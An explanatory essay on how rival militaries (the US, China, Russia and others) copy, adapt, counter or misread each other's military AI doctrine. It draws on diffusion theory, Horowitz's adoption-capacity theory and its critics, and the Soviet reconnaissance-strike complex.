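# How Rival Armed Forces Copy and Misread Each Other's Military AI Doctrine

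## What it means for a military doctrine to spread

Military doctrine is the set of official principles by which an armed force organises, trains and fights. Armed forces write it for their own officers, but rivals also read it, and they borrow from it, prepare against it or misunderstand it. The United States and China, and in recent wars Russia, Ukraine and Iran, are working out how to fight with artificial intelligence (AI) that sorts information, proposes targets and steers weapons, and each studies what its opponents are doing.

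Laksmana (2019), in *Imitation Game*, a study of how Japan and Indonesia took up Western military models, noted that some writers use "doctrine" to mean only a force's settled beliefs about how to fight, while others include officer education, administration and relations with politicians. The Indonesian Army's Foundational Doctrine, which the army issued in one version in 1965 and another in 1966, is an example of doctrine in the formal sense. An operational concept is a proposed way of fighting that may never become doctrine. Britain's Ministry of Defence published one, Multi-Domain Integration, in November 2020. According to RAND's *How do Russia, China, Iran and North Korea approach multi-domain integration*, it aims to gain an advantage by combining action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace with the work of other ministries and allies.

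A force that meets a rival's new idea can respond in several ways. Emulation is deliberate copying. Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff, in a definition that RealClearWorld's *Emulation and Military Change in Russia* (2020) applies to the Russian reforms of 2008, called it "importing new tools and ways of war through imitation of other military organizations". Argentina, Brazil and Chile did this around 1900, when, as João Resende-Santos showed, they built mass armies on European models. Adaptation means taking over the idea but changing it to suit one's own aims or habits of command. Japan in the late nineteenth century hired French, German and British instructors on commercial contracts, and the contracts let Japanese officers control what came in and reshape it. (Farrell and Terriff use "adaptation" more widely, as E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* notes, for any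 adjustment of existing methods, with or without a foreign model.)

Countering means defeating an innovation instead of copying it, for example by jamming an enemy's drones. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol, 2022) treats the two as distinct strategies and traces Russia's movement from countering towards copying. In practice, armed forces often do both at once. Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues that they imitate and counter new technology so fast that being first brings little lasting benefit. The Signal (2025) illustrated his argument with Ukraine and Russia, which both have drones and know how to stop them.

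Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that a rival thinks and will act as one would oneself. A British planner would make this mistake by reading a Russian text on combining cyber and ground operations and concluding that Russia has its own version of Multi-Domain Integration with the same purpose. RAND researchers warned the Ministry of Defence against projecting Western concepts onto its adversaries in this way, and added that those adversaries do not perfectly understand Western intentions either.

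### Two uses of AI, and three places for a person

Most military AI that matters for doctrine is either decision support or autonomy in weapons. Decision-support software sifts drone and satellite images, intercepted signals and field reports. It marks what looks like a missile launcher, for example, ranks it against other targets, and may suggest which unit should strike it and when. A staff officer then accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. Weapons with some autonomy do part of the navigating, target recognition or attacking themselves. The degree of autonomy varies. For example, a drone may fly the last kilometre without a radio link towards a target that its pilot picked.

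China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), pursue both. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) listed AI purchases for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition, and reported work on autonomous air, land and sea vehicles and on neural networks to guide missiles. Officers in many countries describe combat as an "OODA loop", in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, and the side that completes the loop faster gains the advantage. One expectation behind both uses is that AI will shorten every step.

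Shortening the steps raises the question of how much control a person keeps. A gun that defends a warship against incoming missiles could work in three ways. With a human "in the loop", the gun's computer tracks the missile but fires only when a sailor approves that shot. With a human "on the loop", the computer fires by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the computer selects its target and fires, and nobody can intervene.

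These phrases describe a person's position in the decision process, but not how much that person knows or how long they have to decide. An officer with ten seconds to judge each target that a machine proposes is still, formally, in the loop. Decision-support systems can therefore strain human judgement as much as autonomous weapons do, even though they never fire anything. A person's role can also differ by level of command. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, read 52 Chinese articles and found that most writers wanted people to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, with only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A minority expected machines to replace people altogether because combat would become too fast and complex. A government could therefore sincerely promise "human control" and still field weapons that pick their own targets.

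### Four depths

Laksmana distinguishes the spread of a military idea, which is a process with an item, a route and an adopter, from emulation, which is one possible result at the end. The result can be slight or thorough. Four depths are worth separating:

1. Vocabulary. Officers and officials use the rival's terms.
2. Published theory. Military writers explain the idea, argue about it and work out what it would mean for their own force.
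3. Organisation and equipment. The force creates units, changes careers and training, or buys systems to suit the idea.
4. Practice in the field. Units actually fight, or at least exercise, in the new way.

Britain is an example of the first depth. The language of "multi-domain" warfare, which the US Army popularised, runs through recent British doctrine. In *Sources of military change*, Morgan-Owen, Fox and Gould (2023) judged this to be "cosmetic" emulation, driven more by politics inside the defence establishment than by a considered decision to adopt a new practice. If that can happen between close allies who train together, a shared word between rivals is weak evidence that one has adopted the other's practice.

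Chinese writing on "intelligentized" warfare, the PLA's term for war that AI shapes, has clearly reached the second depth. Bresnick counted thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles by Chinese strategists on AI and related technologies in war. Yet this theory had not become doctrine. When Bresnick wrote, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for such warfare, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded from disagreements among the writers they studied that the PLA had not yet settled what intelligentized warfare fundamentally was.

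Evidence of the third depth includes shifts in money, commands and careers, as in the PLA's reforms that began in 2015. The PLA set up a Strategic Support Force to develop space, cyber, electronic and psychological capabilities, and has since reorganised it into three separate forces. These changes do not prove that the PLA took the design from anyone or that the new units fight well. Laksmana argues that importing arms means nothing unless the importer also changes how it organises, trains and uses its people.

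His two cases show how much the third and fourth depths can differ. Indonesia sent thousands of officers through American training during the Cold War. But Washington wanted the programme mainly as a tool against communism, and an American education did not bring Indonesian officers better careers; only about 16 per cent of 677 army generals had any. The army applied American ideas inconsistently and only in part in its major operations. In Japan under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912), roughly half of 684 generals and admirals had a background in Western studies, and officers with that background were more likely to reach the highest ranks. By the war with China in the 1890s, the whole organisation had changed. The difference between the two cases lay less in the quality of the foreign ideas than in whether the people who understood them rose to positions where they could use them.

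Laksmana measures depth separately from faithfulness, which is the likeness between the result and the original. A force may use a borrowed idea in combat after changing it so much that its inventors would hardly recognize it. Forces also don't always go through the scale's four steps in order. The RAND researchers found signs of multi-domain thinking in the reforms, purchases and operations of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, in some cases without any explicit doctrine to match.

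The original doctrine may also be less developed than it looks. Davis Ellison and Tim Sweijs of the Dutch think tank HCSS did field research on multi-domain operations in eight places, including the United States, and found that the concept fell short of a worked-out theory of success and depended on immature technology. A rival that reads only the American publications could copy something the Americans themselves have not managed to do.

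### Copying or parallel invention

If two rival armies both begin to use AI to pick out vehicles in drone footage, quite possibly neither copied the other. Both have too much footage and too few analysts, and both can hire engineers who know the same published methods. Public policy scholars have long worried about mistaking independent choices for copying, because governments often adopt similar laws in quick succession. Braun and Gilardi (2006) use the term "spurious diffusion" for patterns that look like spread but come from fully independent decisions. Adam (2015) reports that Volden and colleagues raised the same objection, arguing that separate states solving their own problems could produce much of the evidence that scholars had attributed to learning.

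Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, proposed reserving the word "diffusion" for "uncoordinated interdependence", in which one actor's choice affects another's without any agreement between them. According to *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, they distinguished it from two other sources of similar decisions: similar responses to similar conditions, and coordinated action, whether willing or forced. Rivals seldom coordinate doctrine, so when their doctrines look alike, the main alternative to diffusion is that they responded similarly to similar conditions. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish such responses from copying.

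The first condition for a doctrine to spread is exposure, since armed forces can't copy what they have never encountered, but exposure is only weak evidence of spread. The United States publishes a great deal about its military plans. Bresnick sorted the Chinese papers he studied into seven categories, one of which covers how other armed forces, mostly the American, developed particular AI systems. Chinese specialists clearly know the American work, but this doesn't show whether it changed what they did.

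Explicit citation is better evidence that a doctrine has spread. An officer who names an American concept and recommends a Chinese version has documented the borrowing himself. But citations can overstate or understate a rival's influence. A writer may invoke the rival to win money for a project he already wanted, or leave the rival out because admitting the influence is embarrassing or imprudent.

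Timing can rule copying out, if the supposed copy came first. It can seldom prove it, because a common event may have set both sides moving. Pollpeter and Kerrigan began their collection of articles on 18 October 2017, the day Xi Jinping told the Party Congress that the PLA would speed up military intelligentization. An article from the following month may owe its existence to that speech and nothing directly to Washington. (Xi's advisers may of course have been reading American documents, in which case the borrowing happened one level up.)

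The strongest evidence of borrowing is a shared detail that the task did not require. Any army that thinks about speed will want to find and strike the enemy sooner, so sharing that aim does not show borrowing. But an army can pursue it without dividing the process into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised that division, and Chinese writers on intelligent warfare use it routinely. This is about as strong as evidence of borrowing gets, though it shows borrowing only at the first two depths, words and theory.

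Even when two armies share a detail of doctrine, both may have taken it from a third party, such as the same Soviet theorist. Francis Galton told anthropologists in 1889 that similar customs in different societies may all derive from a single model, so an observer who treats them as separate cases counts one thing several times. Copying is also rarely the whole explanation. Braun and Gilardi note that domestic causes commonly operate alongside diffusion, so it is usually sensible to conclude that a rival's example hastened or shaped a change that local pressures were already driving.

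### What open journals can show

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese thinking on military AI comes from articles available to anyone who reads Chinese and has a subscription. In one study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12; most of the rest gave no affiliation. Over three-quarters appeared in journals under the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

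These authors worried about poor data, weak sensors, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and AI that commanders could not trust. Their articles are good evidence of what specialists were discussing, because they were writing for one another in Chinese and Bresnick thought it unlikely that they would deliberately mislead that audience. The articles are much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do. Many of the authors had no access to secret programmes, and those who did might not have been allowed to write about them. Criticising the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treated recommendations such as "China should develop better sensors" as veiled admissions of a shortcoming, which is reasonable but still an inference. Censors may also have removed other articles entirely. Bresnick did not claim that his authors influenced anyone in the PLA.

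Pollpeter and Kerrigan's 52 articles came from six outlets with ties to the party, the government or the armed forces. Three-quarters were from PLA-affiliated organisations, including the PLA's official newspaper. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warned that even these might not represent official policy. Their collection stops in December 2020 and Bresnick's in December 2022, and military AI has changed a great deal since.

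Published doctrine can be unreliable even without secrecy or censorship, because it may serve purposes other than describing how soldiers will fight. Even in Britain, which has a free press, the armed forces used opaque visions of future war in their doctrine to entrench their own role in government, according to *The politics of future war*. Laksmana adds that a force can rewrite its manuals without changing how it essentially works, and that some forces have no tradition of written doctrine, so the absence of published doctrine means little in their case.

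Claims about the third and fourth depths therefore need other evidence, such as purchase records, new units, changes in training, exercises, and above all the conduct of forces at war. Such evidence is scarcer than articles, and there is almost no wartime evidence for China because it has not fought a major war since 1979.

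## Why rivals copy, and what stops them

Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon's army after a crushing defeat at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. France copied Prussia in turn after losing to it in 1870. By the 1880s the two armies had so much in common that it is hard to say which features belonged to which. Most scholars accept that armed forces copy each other, but they disagree about why. The reason affects what a rival will copy next and how well.

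### Competition and respectability

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states copy each other because they compete. No higher authority protects states, so each must protect itself, and a state that ignores a better way of fighting may lose a war to one that adopts it. States therefore tend to copy the methods of the most successful power, even if they don't admire it or share its aims.

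Resende-Santos based his study of the South American armies on Waltz's theory and extended it in two ways, according to a Chinese article whose title means *New Elite Groups, Institutional Capacity and States' Military Emulation*. He classed copying as "internal balancing", in which a state answers a threat by strengthening itself, and he expected more copying where the threat was greater. Argentina fits this expectation. Resende-Santos's chapter *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930* (2009) opens with the country's war minister warning in 1896 that "it is no longer possible to improvise armies as in the past". Two years later a journalist complained of an imbalance in favour of the "Chilean hordes". The South Americans also chose which forces to copy by their results. They had admired the French army until Prussia beat it, and at sea they already followed the British, according to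 a review quoted in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009).

Another explanation comes from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field, such as schools or hospitals, end up so alike even when the likeness doesn't make them work better. They called the process institutional isomorphism and traced it to three pressures. An organisation that depends on another has to meet its demands (coercive pressure). An organisation unsure what to do copies one that looks successful (mimetic pressure). Professionals with the same training carry the same standards wherever they work (normative pressure).

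Coercive pressure works mainly between allies, since Washington can insist on common procedures in NATO but can't impose them on Beijing. Mimetic and normative pressure can also act between rivals. Armed forces still don't know which uses of AI will win wars, and DiMaggio and Powell thought that sort of uncertainty made organisations imitate each other. Normative pressure can arise because Chinese and American engineers read much of the same research.

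Theo Farrell applied this reasoning to armed forces, using the case of the Irish Army. Irish fighters had won independence through guerrilla war, and the new state could not match Britain in open battle. Its army nevertheless adopted the conventional form of the larger forces it might have had to fight. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applied Farrell's argument to AI. Some air forces may avoid swarms of cheap, disposable aircraft because they think a proper air force should have a small number of advanced, piloted ones. On Waltz's account, an air force that could win with swarms would eventually buy them anyway.

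Few real cases separate the two explanations so neatly. Colin Elman tried to do so by studying the tank forces that the United States and the Soviet Union built between the world wars. He found that competition and organisational habit each explained only part of what happened, though competition explained more. In his revised account, a state's response depends on how much the new practice threatens or helps it, how good its information is, and how likely and how intense it expects war to be. Good information about military AI is hard to get, because rivals know most of it only from publications and demonstrations.

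### Whether a force can change

Both explanations concern the motive for copying, but a strong motive doesn't explain why some states copy late or never. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, kept Waltz's account of the motive and added the state's ability to extract resources from its own society. A vulnerable state has reason to copy the leading powers or to counter them with its own inventions, but the resources it can extract limit how far it can do either.

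Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon, also considered conditions within the armed forces. Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. Although it had money, dangerous rivals and more prestige than any other navy, it used the new ship mostly to launch aircraft that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and transformed naval war.

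Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, generalised from cases like this one into adoption-capacity theory. The theory concerns "major military innovations", which combine a technology with a new way of using it, so carrier warfare counts but the carrier alone does not. According to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, his account starts at a "demonstration point", when the first mover shows everyone what the innovation can do, as the United States did with nuclear weapons at Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, develop a counter to it, side with the first mover, join others against it, or declare themselves neutral.

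What they choose, and whether it works, depends on two quantities:

- **Financial intensity** is the money an innovation takes. The main component is the cost of each unit. An innovation also costs a force less when civilians want the underlying technology too, because companies then pay for much of its development.
- **Organisational capital** is a force's capacity to change its doctrine, education and training. Horowitz estimated it in three ways: how broadly the force defines its purpose, how much of its budget goes on experiments, and how old it is. He counted age from the last change of regime or the last major war the country lost, on the theory that organisations stiffen as they get older.

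Each innovation requires some amount of both. A state that has more than the required amount should succeed if it tries, and one that falls short should fail or choose another response. Horowitz did not claim that nothing else matters. A state's interests, its geography and its domestic politics also shape whether it wants the innovation at all. The combinations lead to quite different predictions:

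| Money required | Reorganisation required | Expected pattern | Horowitz's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Very few adopt, slowly; the first mover keeps its lead for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and pull further ahead of the rest | Nuclear weapons |
| Medium | Medium | The major powers follow, and newcomers can gain on the leader | Battle fleets |
| Low | High | Young, flexible organisations adopt; old and successful ones struggle | Suicide terrorism |
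| Low | Low | Nearly everyone adopts quickly, and the lead soon disappears | None of the four |

Aircraft carriers are Horowitz's clearest case. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. China's navy had worked on it for about twenty years by 2018, when Horowitz wrote that the navy was only beginning to become competent. Most countries never tried, and either lived with American naval supremacy or prepared to defeat it with submarines and anti-ship missiles, a far more popular response, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

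Nuclear weapons are extremely expensive, but a force can use them without reorganizing, and even a crude one confers enormous power. Many states that could have built them instead accepted American protection, along with the obligations of an alliance. Horowitz also noted that the cost falls as more scientists learn how to build them. The difficulty of adopting a technology can therefore change over time, which matters a good deal for anything that runs on computers.

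Battle fleets also fit the theory, with one complication. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, an all-big-gun battleship that outclassed every other warship afloat, it made its own large fleet obsolete along with everyone else's. Germany had less experience but also fewer ships that became obsolete, and after an early period of inferiority it gained on Britain.

Horowitz chose suicide terrorism to test whether the theory holds outside states. The tactic is cheap, but it requires a group to recruit and train people in new ways and to give up experienced members. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz, 2010) reports that the established groups that flourished before the 1980s, such as the Provisional IRA, the Basque group ETA and the Palestine Liberation Organization, all failed to adopt it in the short and medium term. Al-Qaeda had money and willing members but lacked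 the know-how, so in the 1990s it sent people to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep theological differences. Horowitz argued that al-Qaeda's advantage was having no old way of operating to defend.

### Trouble with the measurements

The most damaging criticism of Horowitz's theory also concerns suicide terrorism. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, specialists in military technology, reanalysed his data and concluded that the case did not support the theory. Their main objection was to how Horowitz calculated a group's age, by subtracting its founding year from 2006. *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) points out that a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later therefore got an age of 23. The measure recorded how recently a group began. Of the 41 groups in the data that used suicide attacks, 18 began after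 the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some may have formed because they already wanted to use suicide attacks.

They also objected that Horowitz treated every group as equally interested in suicide attacks, so he counted groups that saw no use for them as unable to adopt them. As a rough measure of need, they used the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that a group facing a well-protected enemy has more reason to use suicide attacks. When they included this measure, Horowitz's organisational variable had no statistically significant effect in seven of nine models.

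Horowitz replied that they had misunderstood him. He said he had drawn on a wide range of management research, some of which does link age to rigidity, and that the important question was whether a group began before or after suicide bombing first appeared in the early 1980s. He also thought armoured vehicles were a poor guide to how well police stations and bases were protected, and noted that the vehicle data ended in 2001. Gilli and Gilli accepted that their measure was imperfect but answered, persuasively, that a group's founding date still can't distinguish a flexible organisation from one that developed while watching others use the tactic. Other explanations are still possible. Robert Braun and Michael Genkin, in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* (2014), attributed much of the pattern to collectivism in the surrounding culture.

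A broader problem is that the argument risks being circular. The Yale reviewer complained that Horowitz never properly defined organisational capital, and that an analyst can end up inferring that a force had it from the fact that the force succeeded. Horowitz also scored how much organisational capital an innovation requires by how much its first adopter had. The reviewer also thought he set the bar for success too high, so that France's *Charles de Gaulle* carrier seemed not to count. Determination can also make up for a good deal, as North Korea has nuclear weapons despite being among the poorest countries in the world.

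These problems don't refute the theory, because the naval cases don't depend on the terrorism statistics, and Gilli and Gilli themselves argued that organisational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. But age is a poor measure of how adaptable today's armed forces are. By Horowitz's definition, the PLA dates from the change of regime in 1949. The American armed forces might date from the 1770s or from 1975, depending on whether Vietnam counts as a major war that the United States lost. The 1975 date would make them the younger and, under the theory, more adaptable organisation, but that is little help in judging whether either force can run a war through software.

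### Testing the theories on the PLA

In 2021 Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, compared the main theories of military change with the Chinese case. Besides Waltz, Resende-Santos and Horowitz, she considered three scholars who explain change by causes within a country. Barry Posen argued that soldiers resist new doctrine until worried civilian leaders force it on them. Owen Cote attributed change to competition between the services. Stephen Rosen thought change came when senior officers opened a path to promotion for younger ones with new skills. Kania also considered Dima Adamsky's argument that a force's strategic culture shapes how it interprets a technology.

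Kania saw the PLA as driven by competition with the United States. It wants to equal the American armed forces and then overtake them, but she expected it to use new technology differently because its strategic culture, organisation and operational needs differ. In October 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the PLA's Science and Technology Commission, presented military AI as a chance to "overtake on the bend". The phrase recurs in Chinese military writing and refers to a racing driver who takes the inside line while the leader is still turning. Germany had a similar opportunity when the *Dreadnought* made Britain's older battleships obsolete.

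The same evidence gives some support to several of the other theories. By August 2014 Xi Jinping was urging the PLA to keep up with global military change, which looks like Posen's pressure from above, although Posen had in mind the division between civilians and soldiers, which differs from China's division between party and army. In January 2018 the Academy of Military Science brought in more than 120 researchers from across the armed forces. Rosen and Horowitz would both see this as an attempt to develop the people an innovation needs, but only if those researchers later gain influence over operations. One country in one period can't show which theory is right, because most of them predict that the PLA would invest in AI. They differ over what happens next. Waltz would expect armed forces to become more like whichever one proves most successful, Adamsky would expect lasting differences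 in how they use AI, and Horowitz would expect trouble wherever AI threatens the standing of powerful officers.

### When the blueprint is not enough

A force with the money and the will to reorganise may still be unable to build the weapon it wants to copy. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares Germany's effort to match the *Dreadnought* with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Imperial Germany built a comparable battleship. China had advantages that Germany lacked, including huge foreign investment and extensive espionage, but still struggled. Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have become so much more complex that latecomers no longer save time and money by using the leader's research, the "advantage of backwardness" that scholars have often assumed.

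In Gady's 2019 interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, the Gillis explained why advanced weapons are hard to copy. Much of the knowledge behind them is tacit, meaning that thousands of people learn it by doing the work and it isn't written down. A stolen design may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. Tiny errors can be fatal, and Mauro Gilli's examples included impurities in a turbine blade, slight variations in the width of a cooling hole, and mistakes in flight-control code. Even a perfect component may corrode because of the part next to it. He said China had worked on one class of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than 20 billion dollars on aircraft engines in the previous decade, yet its most advanced ones were still exploding in ground tests.

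The 2019 argument does not prove that copying fails. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) credited China's strategy of absorbing foreign technology with most of the PLA's capabilities at the time, but listed the difficulty of copying advanced systems among its limits. These findings are compatible because a force can become formidable by absorbing many good-enough technologies and still lag on the few machines that are hardest to build.

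Software weakens the argument in one respect, because a trained algorithm is a file. Training it may take a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less and copying it takes almost none. Horowitz's example was the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone that a pilot flies remotely. A version that flew itself would look the same from the outside, because only the software would differ. Google released its TensorFlow machine-learning tools to the public in 2015, and American and Chinese companies have since published complete trained models that anyone can download.

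The rest of a military AI system is harder to transfer than the model, so a rival that stole an American targeting model would get only the part that is easiest to build or download. A program that identifies tanks needs images from the sensors that will feed it, taken in the weather and terrain where it will work. It also has to work while an enemy tries to fool it, and it has to survive jamming, which commercial software doesn't. Collecting and labelling the data, testing the system under attack, and knowing when to distrust it all take tacit knowledge. The Chinese specialists whom Bresnick studied worried about these problems too.

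Software makes copying easier, but mostly for tasks that civilians also need done. Horowitz made a similar distinction. Image recognition has obvious commercial counterparts, but software that coordinates a battle at machine speed has hardly any, so he expected the battle software to give its first user a longer lead.

### Three technologies on the same scale

The theory is more useful when applied before the results are known. To avoid the circularity that the Yale reviewer criticised, the scores below are based on what each technology costs and whose job it changes, not on who has adopted it. The scores are judgements, and the theory predicts the order of adoption but not the timing.

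| Technology | Money required | Reorganisation required | Who should adopt it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones | Low | Low to buy, high to use in great numbers | Nearly everyone, first; young forces and forces at war reorganise around them soonest |
| AI target recognition | Medium | Low while it assists analysts | Forces that already own good sensors, fairly quickly |
| AI command network | High | High | The United States and China, slowly; others join an ally's network or attack the enemy's |

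The simplest small attack drones cost hundreds of dollars, and their motors, cameras and radios come from a large civilian market. A platoon can learn to use a few without anyone at headquarters losing their job. Under the theory, they should therefore spread quickly, including to poor states and armed groups, and whoever adopts them first should lead only briefly.

In 2019 Mauro Gilli thought events had vindicated his scepticism about drones. He argued that simple countermeasures worked against them, reliable drones were hard to make, and most countries lacked the communications to operate them, so the debate about drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". Russia and Ukraine have since used small drones on an enormous scale. Gilli was right about countermeasures, but he had in mind larger, American-type aircraft, and his argument still has force for those. In a War on the Rocks article,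 the Gillis extended their point about minute errors to unmanned aircraft, where a small flaw can expose the machine to enemy defences.

The need to reorganise rises steeply with the number of drones. Using them by the hundred thousand requires new units, new suppliers and constant design changes, and it takes money from aircraft whose pilots run the air force. The United States Navy had a prototype drone, the X-47B, that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. Instead of developing an armed drone from it, the navy bought an unmanned tanker to refuel aircraft with pilots, which Horowitz read as a sign of bureaucratic resistance. This suggests that rich peacetime forces will acquire drones early but reorganise around them late. Horowitz later discussed why Western military bureaucracies struggle to adapt with the *Economist*'s Shashank Joshi on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*,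 an episode about Ukraine.

The civilian market pays for much of the research behind AI target recognition, but a force still has to gather military images and harden the system. A country with no reconnaissance drones or satellites also gains little from software that sifts their footage. The cost of adopting AI target recognition is therefore at least medium, which favours forces that are already well equipped.

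Adopting military AI requires little organisational change as long as the software helps analysts do their existing work faster. Project Maven, the American programme that began by automating the analysis of drone video, is an example, and Horowitz expected it to meet little resistance because it threatened no high-status profession. The prediction is that major powers and wealthier middle ones will adopt such software quickly, leaving the pioneer with no lasting lead. Adoption would require more organisational change if the same software were put in a missile and chose the target itself, because officers would lose a decision they now make. Many forces would then probably adopt it more slowly, whatever the technology allows.

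**An AI command network** would join the sensors, headquarters and weapons of several services, and use software to recommend who should strike what. The money goes on satellites, communications, data centres and years of integration. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) put world military spending on AI at 9.2 billion dollars in 2023, double the year before, and forecast 38.8 billion for 2028. The 2023 figure is less than the price of one *Ford*-class carrier, at over 13 billion, and even the forecast would pay for only a few. These totals probably leave out most of the satellites and radios that a command network needs, so they may make one look cheaper than it is.

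The organisational demands are harder to meet. Horowitz expected such systems to require new specialities and a promotion system that lets people who understand both operations and algorithms rise. Each service would have to share data it now controls, and generals would have to trust recommendations that arrive faster than their staffs can check them. These systems rank with the aircraft carrier on the scale, and its history suggests that any force will need decades to use them well, although software improves faster than ships do. A force that learns to use them well should keep its lead for some time.

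Most countries will therefore probably respond as they did to carriers. Some will try to defeat the network by jamming its links, corrupting its data or striking its headquarters. Others will connect to an ally's network and accept that the ally can cut them off. They will also depend on companies, which own much of the equipment. Tech Policy Press' *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* reports that Planet Labs, an American satellite-imaging firm, indefinitely withheld pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request, releasing them only case by case.

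It is much less clear which of the two great powers should manage it first. The United States has more experience of joint operations and a long habit of paying for experiments, both of which count in its favour. But as the leading power it has the most to lose from change, and Horowitz warned that leading forces often notice too late that they are failing to adapt. The PLA has less invested in the American way of fighting, and its leaders can order a reorganisation, but its commanders have had almost no recent war in which to test the new arrangement.

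This assumes that rivals can tell when someone has succeeded. Horowitz's sequence begins with a public demonstration, which carriers and atomic bombs provided. Analysts can watch a shipyard build a carrier, but they can't observe the quality of a rival's algorithms in the same way. He expected governments facing this uncertainty to assume the worst about each other and hurry.

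## How precision and network warfare passed between rivals

In the late 1970s American engineers were developing weapons to destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front line. Most American officers saw a better way to destroy tanks, but Soviet officers who followed the work concluded that it would transform war. Over the next twenty years the Soviet interpretation spread to the United States and then to Israel, and it affected how China and Russia prepared to fight American forces. The main idea is that the side that connects its sensors to its long-range weapons fastest will win, and armed forces now want AI largely to speed up that connection.

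The fullest account of the exchange is Dima Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), which compares the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel.

### A Soviet theory of American weapons

The Soviet army planned to attack western Europe in successive waves, or echelons. The later waves would wait spread out in the rear, where they made poor nuclear targets, and then rush through gaps the first wave had opened. NATO could hardly use tactical nuclear weapons against them once they were close to its own troops, and it had too few tanks to stop them all at the front.

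The United States planned to hit the later waves of a Soviet attack before they arrived. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined several projects into a programme named Assault Breaker. An airborne radar would find moving columns of vehicles, and missiles would release small munitions that steered themselves onto individual tanks. The US Army's AirLand Battle doctrine of 1982 and NATO's plan for Follow-on Forces Attack both relied on such strikes.

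Soviet theorists were already thinking about the same technologies in broader terms. Adamsky explains in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* that they had identified two earlier military revolutions in the twentieth century, one from mechanisation and one from nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they decided that microelectronics, sensors and precision weapons had begun a third. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who became chief of the General Staff in 1977, took up the idea, and officers known for writing about future war moved into key posts.

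The Soviet military studied the West closely. From 1978 the Soviet journal on foreign armed forces ran an unprecedented number of articles on Western sensors, long-range weapons and automated command. By 1980 the General Staff's classified journal was analysing AirLand Battle doctrine, two years before the US Army issued it.

Tanks move and hide, so a commander has little time to strike one after finding it. If the scouts, the headquarters and the missile battery belong to separate organisations, the report may reach the battery after the tanks have gone. Soviet theorists therefore proposed joining all three in a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Sensors on the ground, in the air and in space would find the target, an automated command post would assign it to a weapon, and a precision missile would hit it. A smaller version, the reconnaissance-fire complex, would do the same with shorter-range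 weapons. In 1984, as Watts (2011) recounts, Ogarkov said that such technology would make non-nuclear weapons at least ten times more destructive.

They concluded that this had consequences well beyond tanks. If a defender could strike an army while it was still assembling, the attacker would no longer choose when the battle began, and the line between attack and defence would blur. They also thought a large war in Europe might stay non-nuclear. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky's 1930s theory of "deep operations" already gave them a vocabulary for these ideas, since it described simultaneous attacks through the whole depth of an enemy's forces.

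They also devised the "operational manoeuvre group" as a direct counter. This force of at least one reinforced armoured division would break into NATO's rear early, before Western missiles could destroy the waves of troops behind it.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was a reaction. In *Engaging the Enemy* (1993), which draws on Soviet military journals and interviews with retired General Staff officers, Kimberly Marten Zisk argued that the Cold War included a race in doctrine as well as in arms. She held that Soviet officers responded to changes in NATO's plans with new doctrine and, contrary to Posen's theory, did so without politicians forcing them. Adamsky agrees that Soviet writers drew much of their material from Western doctrine, but he points out that they were discussing a third revolution before that doctrine existed. The timing supports him on the general theory, while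 Zisk's argument fits the manoeuvre group better, since it was a response to a specific NATO plan.

Each side also credited the other with inventing the reconnaissance-strike complex. Soviet writers attributed it to the American armed forces, and the Soviet military dictionary listed it as a "foreign term". American specialists found no equivalent in their own vocabulary and called it a Soviet innovation. Americans later said that the Soviets, watching tests of Assault Breaker, had given them far more credit than they deserved. The Pentagon was running a set of weapons projects, and the Soviets saw in them a complete way of fighting.

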